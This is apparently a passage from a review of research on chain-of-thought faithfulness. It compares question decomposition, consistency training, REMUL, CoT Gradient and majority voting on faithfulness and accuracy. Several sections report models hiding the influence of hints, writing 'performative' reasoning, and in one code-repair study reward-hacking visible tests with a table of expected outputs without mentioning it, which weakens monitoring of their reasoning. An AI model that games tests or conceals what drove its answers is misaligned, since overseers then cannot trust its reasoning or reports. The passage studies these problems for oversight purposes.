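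Decomposition could now also conceal an influence that CoT would reveal. By a simple keyword count, models acknowledged hints in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their answers only about 28.6% of the time. Factored decomposition normally passes on only the answers. If a subquestion repeated the user's suggestion and the model reasoned that it should go along with the user, the subanswer might follow the suggestion without including that reasoning.

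### When a model argues for "no" both times

Reasoning can be biased without any hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. Exactly one question in each pair should get a "yes".

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said no in 198 of 200 attempts, typically on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When the places were swapped, the same reasoning should have led it to say yes, but it said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

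Factored decomposition seems well suited to this problem because both versions of the question would lead to the same subquestions about where each place is. If a model answers "Where is the Ajay River?" without seeing the original question, nothing would bias it toward a fact that leads to "no". It couldn't change the facts to suit its conclusion, though it could still switch its argument at recomposition.

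Stronger models may have little unfaithfulness left to fix, however. Of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini answered 13.5% in a way that met the researchers' criteria for unfaithfulness. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These rates exclude milder bias, because the criteria require accuracy on the two versions to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Newer models also don't always have lower rates. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.84%, compared with 0.45% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

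### Easy questions and early answers

A different problem has probably become more common as models have improved. If a model knows the answer at once, its chain of thought may have no influence on what it says. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They stopped the models at different points in their reasoning and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

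- A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, read the answer from inside the model.
- The model had to answer immediately, as in the truncation test.
- A second model read the text so far and reported which answer it pointed to, if any.

On MMLU, the first two methods could often predict the answer from the beginning, long before the text indicated it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

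To measure this, the researchers compared how quickly the probe and the reader of the text improved as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means that the text kept pace with what was happening inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family also tended to settle on an answer earlier. As with the disputed 2023 finding about model size, this may only mean that the questions are easier for them.

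If researchers repeated the truncation test on a strong model with the 2023 questions, CoT would therefore probably score even lower than its original 10.8. But factored decomposition might score lower too, because a model that can answer the question directly doesn't need the subanswers at recomposition. It is hard to guess whether the gap between the methods would grow or shrink.

### Harder questions and corrected mistakes

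On hard questions, even ordinary CoT strongly affects the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a version of the corruption test on questions that small models had answered correctly, and classified how each model continued after the mistake. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B. BIG-Bench Hard is the set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Ignored the mistake (%) | Corrected it openly (%) | Followed it to a wrong answer (%) |
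|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The harder the benchmark was for the model, the more often a mistake changed its answer. The kinds of mistake also differed between benchmarks, so Jia and Mu ran another test in which they changed only numbers. The model followed 64.5% of these mistakes on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. The last column is the most reliable. Human annotators found that the automatic labels overstated how often the model had corrected itself, but the annotators always agreed with each other on whether it had followed the mistake.

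The 2023 comparison used fairly easy questions, on which the faithfulness of CoT had a lot of room to improve. When a strong model finds a question difficult, its chain of thought may already determine the answer much of the time, so decomposition could improve faithfulness less. The gain from decomposition would then be smallest on the tasks where an overseer most needs to read the reasoning.

Jia and Mu also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. It consistently followed fewer planted mistakes, apparently because it had learned to check its work. Since separate contexts probably make mistakes harder to correct, rerunning the corruption test with a modern reasoning model could show a larger gap than in 2023 without any real gain in faithfulness. Researchers would have to count open corrections separately, as Yee and colleagues did, to distinguish the two.

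## Can reasoning be made more faithful without losing accuracy?

Reasoning can be made modestly more faithful without losing much accuracy, at least in ordinary chains of thought. Researchers have trained models to be less easily swayed by hints, or more open about them, with little or no loss of accuracy. This only partly answers whether training could beat all three of the methods Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested on both faithfulness and accuracy, a question they left open in 2023. The studies below don't train models to decompose questions or compare their results with factored decomposition.

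### Changing the prompt

The simplest approach is to ask the model for more faithful reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tried this in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, where DeepSeek-V3.2 had to label 100 short film reviews as positive or negative. They measured *step necessity*, the percentage of reasoning sentences whose removal changes the answer.

When prompted to explain why each step was necessary, the model wrote more steps (17.6 per review instead of 12.3), but step necessity was only 15.4%, compared with 14.1% for the standard prompt. Prompting the model to go through the signs of sentiment one by one raised step necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

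The fall in accuracy is about four standard errors by the unpaired formula, so it is probably real. The rise in necessity is harder to interpret. The standard prompt scored 14.1% in one comparison, 11.9% in the other and 10.8% in a larger run, so the measure can vary by about three points with the same prompt. A model that is less sure of its answer may also change it more readily when a sentence is missing, so the higher necessity could be a side effect of the lower accuracy.

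The task also requires little reasoning, since DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled reviews about one point more accurately without it. One prompt did badly on one easy task, which is weak evidence of a general trade-off.

### Training a model to ignore a bias

An early training method came from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. It teaches a model to reason in the same way whether or not the prompt contains a bias:

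1. Ask the model a question with no bias in the prompt, and save its chain of thought.
2. Add a bias to the question, such as a remark in which the user suggests a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved reasoning in reply to the biased prompt.

This doesn't require anyone to know the right answer or check the reasoning. To measure the effect, the researchers biased the model towards a wrong option and calculated

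biased reasoning rate = P(that option | biased prompt) − P(that option | ordinary prompt).

"Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought" trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to resist only one bias, a suggested answer in the prompt, then tested it on new tasks and on eight other biases. The control was the same model fine-tuned on its own reasoning, with no bias added to the prompts.

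| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased reasoning, suggested answers (points) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Biased reasoning, average of eight other biases (points) | 43 | 38 | 27 |
| Accuracy on ordinary prompts (%) | 62.9 | 61.1 | 61.5 |

Consistency training reduced biased reasoning by 86% when the bias was toward a suggested answer, and by 37% for the other biases. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points, but it fell slightly more in the control, so the loss probably comes from fine-tuning a model on its own output rather than from the consistency training itself.

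These figures compare well with those for factored decomposition, which in 2023 reduced the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions by about 57% but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 4.2 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, questions and measures.

The training lowered accuracy on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes, from 52.4% to 45.0%, perhaps because the model had learned to disregard some of what users write. The method had little effect when the prompt contained a full argument for the wrong option (the rate fell from 67 to 59 points). It had almost no effect on bias from the order of the options, since no prompt can list options without an order.

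Like separate contexts, consistency training makes a bias less influential but doesn't teach the model to disclose it. Chua and colleagues read samples of answers that followed a user's suggestion and found that GPT-3.5-Turbo mentioned the suggestion in 4% of them before training and in none afterwards.

### Rewarding reasoning that other models can follow

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models for faithfulness and accuracy in separate stages. Their method, REMUL, is based on the hypothesis that reasoning is more faithful if other models can follow it to the same answer.

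In the first stage, the model in training (the *speaker*) writes its reasoning and an answer. A program cuts the reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three other models (the *listeners*) each receive the question and one of these fragments at a time, continue the reasoning and give an answer. The speaker's reward is the number of matching answers:

r = Σ over listeners Σ over cuts 1[listener's answer = speaker's answer].

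With three listeners and three cuts, the maximum is 9. The speaker gets the full reward even if everyone agrees on a wrong answer.

In the second stage, the researchers fine-tune a small set of added parameters on correct answers, calculating the error only on the words of the final answer. This teaches the model to answer correctly without directly training it to write different reasoning.

They trained two models of about 14 billion parameters each on 1,250 questions and tested them on four other sets of reasoning problems. To measure faithfulness, they gave the model a hint and counted how often it cited the hint when the hint had changed its answer. They also used versions of the truncation and corruption tests. The table shows unweighted averages over the four sets for Qwen3-14B, one of the two models. The last two scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

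| What the training rewarded | Accuracy (%) | Cited the hint (%) | Truncation | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3 | 65.9 | 42.9 | 69.7 |
| Agreement with listeners only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 48.3 | 73.9 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 38.9 | 68.0 |
| Agreement and correct answers together | 49.8 | 63.7 | 42.8 | 69.7 |
| Citing hints | 46.4 | 78.4 | 38.9 | 67.2 |
| Agreement, then correct answers (REMUL) | 53.0 | 68.4 | 46.2 | 72.8 |

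REMUL improved on the original model in every column. The other model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, gained 1.5 points in accuracy and 2.5 in citing hints.

Training Qwen3-14B on both rewards together left it less accurate than it was before training, and less likely to cite hints. During training, the agreement reward rose slowly while the correctness reward hardly changed. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two rewards conflict when a model learns from both at once. They describe the rewards as equal, but in their formulas a correct answer adds 3 points and full agreement adds 9. A different weighting might have worked better.

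REMUL's gains are small, and so are some of the benchmarks. One has only 120 questions, so its two-point gain in accuracy is two or three questions. The most reliable accuracy result comes from 3,259 logic puzzles, on which Qwen3-14B improved from 32.6% to 35.7%, a gain of about 2.6 standard errors by the unpaired formula.

Agreement among listeners shows that the text is clear, but not that the speaker used that reasoning to reach its answer. A speaker could also earn the reward by revealing its answer in the first few lines. That doesn't seem to have happened much, because it would have lowered the truncation score, which rose on three of the four benchmarks.

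The row for citing hints shows the risk of relying on a single measure of faithfulness. When the researchers rewarded the model for citing hints, it learned to do so far more often without relying more on its reasoning. Its accuracy and both of its other faithfulness scores fell.

The choice of training questions also matters. Training Qwen3-14B with REMUL on questions from FOLIO, one of the four benchmarks, raised its accuracy on FOLIO from 75.3% to 83.0%. But the model then cited hints slightly less often, 61.3% of the time instead of 63.0%.

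### Changing which part of the text a model learns from

Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This update can strengthen the direct route from the prompt to the answer as well as the route through the reasoning. Their method, *CoT Gradient*, lets only the chain-of-thought positions in the text contribute directly to the update. The model still reads the whole prompt.

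They used CoT Gradient to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 maths problems without hints, then tested the model on 1,000 others. Its accuracy matched that of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning throughout training. When they added wrong hints, models trained in either way followed them about equally often. With ordinary training, models that followed a hint acknowledged it in their reasoning less and less often as training went on, while the rate of explicit acknowledgement stayed stable with CoT Gradient.

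Jia and colleagues also report that about 90% of these chains mentioned the hint implicitly, but the rate of explicit mentions is better evidence. In their arithmetic experiment, an implicit mention means only that the hinted number appears in the reasoning. If the same definition applies here, the test is weak, because a model that follows the hint will write that number when it states its answer.

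In another experiment, models had to repair faulty code and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, so their code passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. With ordinary training, the models almost never mentioned the table in their reasoning. Models trained with CoT Gradient still cheated, but they usually mentioned the table, so a monitor reading their reasoning could catch the cheating.

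CoT Gradient therefore makes an influence visible without weakening it much, which is the opposite of what consistency training does. Jia and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 12 billion parameters and caution that it may not work as well on larger models or with subtler shortcuts.

### Taking a vote

Self-consistency, the majority vote over several chains of thought, often raises accuracy without any training. Mehta (2026) tested its effect on faithfulness in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, using four models and 100 GSM8K problems. The faithfulness score is the percentage of chains whose answer differs from the one the model gives with no reasoning. This is the truncation test with all the reasoning removed, and it has the same weakness on easy questions.

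| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains (%) | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 chains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0, 90.0, 86.0 | 54.0, 51.0, 49.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0, 74.3, 74.3 | 27.0, 89.1, 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0, 99.0, 98.0 | 44.0, 47.6, 54.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0, 86.0, 83.0 | 26.0, 21.2, 21.7 |

Mehta suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several chains, which makes its reasoning more faithful and its answers worse. But the model writes each chain separately from the same prompt, with no sign that there will be others, so the average score of a single chain shouldn't depend on how many there are. An error in collecting or reading the answers is a more likely cause of the jump from 27.0% to 89.1%. An accuracy of 74.3% is impossible on exactly 100 problems, which also suggests a problem with the Claude data.

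Voting over five chains raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 12 points (p = 0.031), the only statistically significant change in accuracy, and didn't significantly change its faithfulness. We should expect this because voting chooses the final answer without changing how the model writes each chain. It can therefore raise accuracy without making the individual chains less faithful. However, no single chain explains the result of a vote, so an overseer would have more to read.

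### Are more accurate models less faithful?

If faithfulness and accuracy were in general conflict, we might expect a model to be less faithful on the tasks it does unusually well. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, looked for such a relationship in 12 open reasoning models and seven kinds of task, including maths, code and legal questions. They put flawed reasoning at the start of the model's own chain of thought and let it continue. They count the model as faithful on a question if all of the following are true:

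- Its original reasoning and answer support the same conclusion.
- After the flawed reasoning, it either stays consistent with that reasoning or points out what is wrong with it.
- The flawed reasoning changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning, or its answer.

By this standard, the models were faithful about half the time, ranging from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Across all combinations of model and task, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31), after adjusting for differences between models and between tasks. The data are compatible with no relationship, a weak trade-off or a modest positive link, but not with a strong trade-off.

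This evidence is limited. Under the last condition, a model can fail by openly correcting the flaw and returning to its original answer. The 2023 corruption test has the same problem. The correlation is also across models and tasks, so it doesn't show how making a particular model reason more faithfully would affect its accuracy.

Han and colleagues found a clearer pattern in training. Models fine-tuned on worked examples were less faithful when developers had then added reinforcement learning, at 46.3% instead of 60.1% for MiMo-7B and 50.9% instead of 61.4% for Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that the usual rewards, for a correct answer in the right format, don't encourage a model to keep its reasoning consistent. This fits the REMUL experiment, where rewarding only correct answers made Qwen3-14B more accurate but less faithful. But reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce faithfulness much.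 When applied directly to MiMo's base model, it barely changed the score, from 59.3% to 58.7%.

Basu and Chakraborty come to nearly the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes models faithful. Their best example is OpenAI's o4-mini, with a step necessity of 88% on film reviews, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.4. That figure is hard to believe. When they gave o4-mini the review and just one of its reasoning steps, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, although random guessing between two labels would match about half the time. Perhaps many of its replies contained no readable answer and the test counted these as changes. (DeepSeek-V3.2 repeated its answer 96.7% of the time, so its results don't have this problem.)

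### A general conflict or the cost of a method?

REMUL raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy and all three faithfulness scores on average, so more faithful reasoning doesn't always mean less accurate answers. Both could improve because the original model was below the Pareto frontier. There was still a trade-off between the trained versions. Rewarding only correct answers gave the highest accuracy, rewarding only agreement gave better faithfulness scores than REMUL, and REMUL came between them on both. The conflict therefore seems to depend on what the training rewards and how close a model already is to the frontier.

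The accuracy loss from factored decomposition in 2023 seems specific to that method. The training methods above all use free-form reasoning and keep the question in the model's context, so they avoid the main source of that loss but don't show how to repair it. Re-grounding can recover some of the accuracy, but it may also reintroduce a bias.

Training could plausibly also teach models to write better subquestions for decomposition than they did in 2023. One could adapt REMUL's reward to give a model credit when other models reach the same answers to its subquestions whether or not they see the original question. Training would help less when a subquestion has to repeat most of the prompt, including any bias in it.
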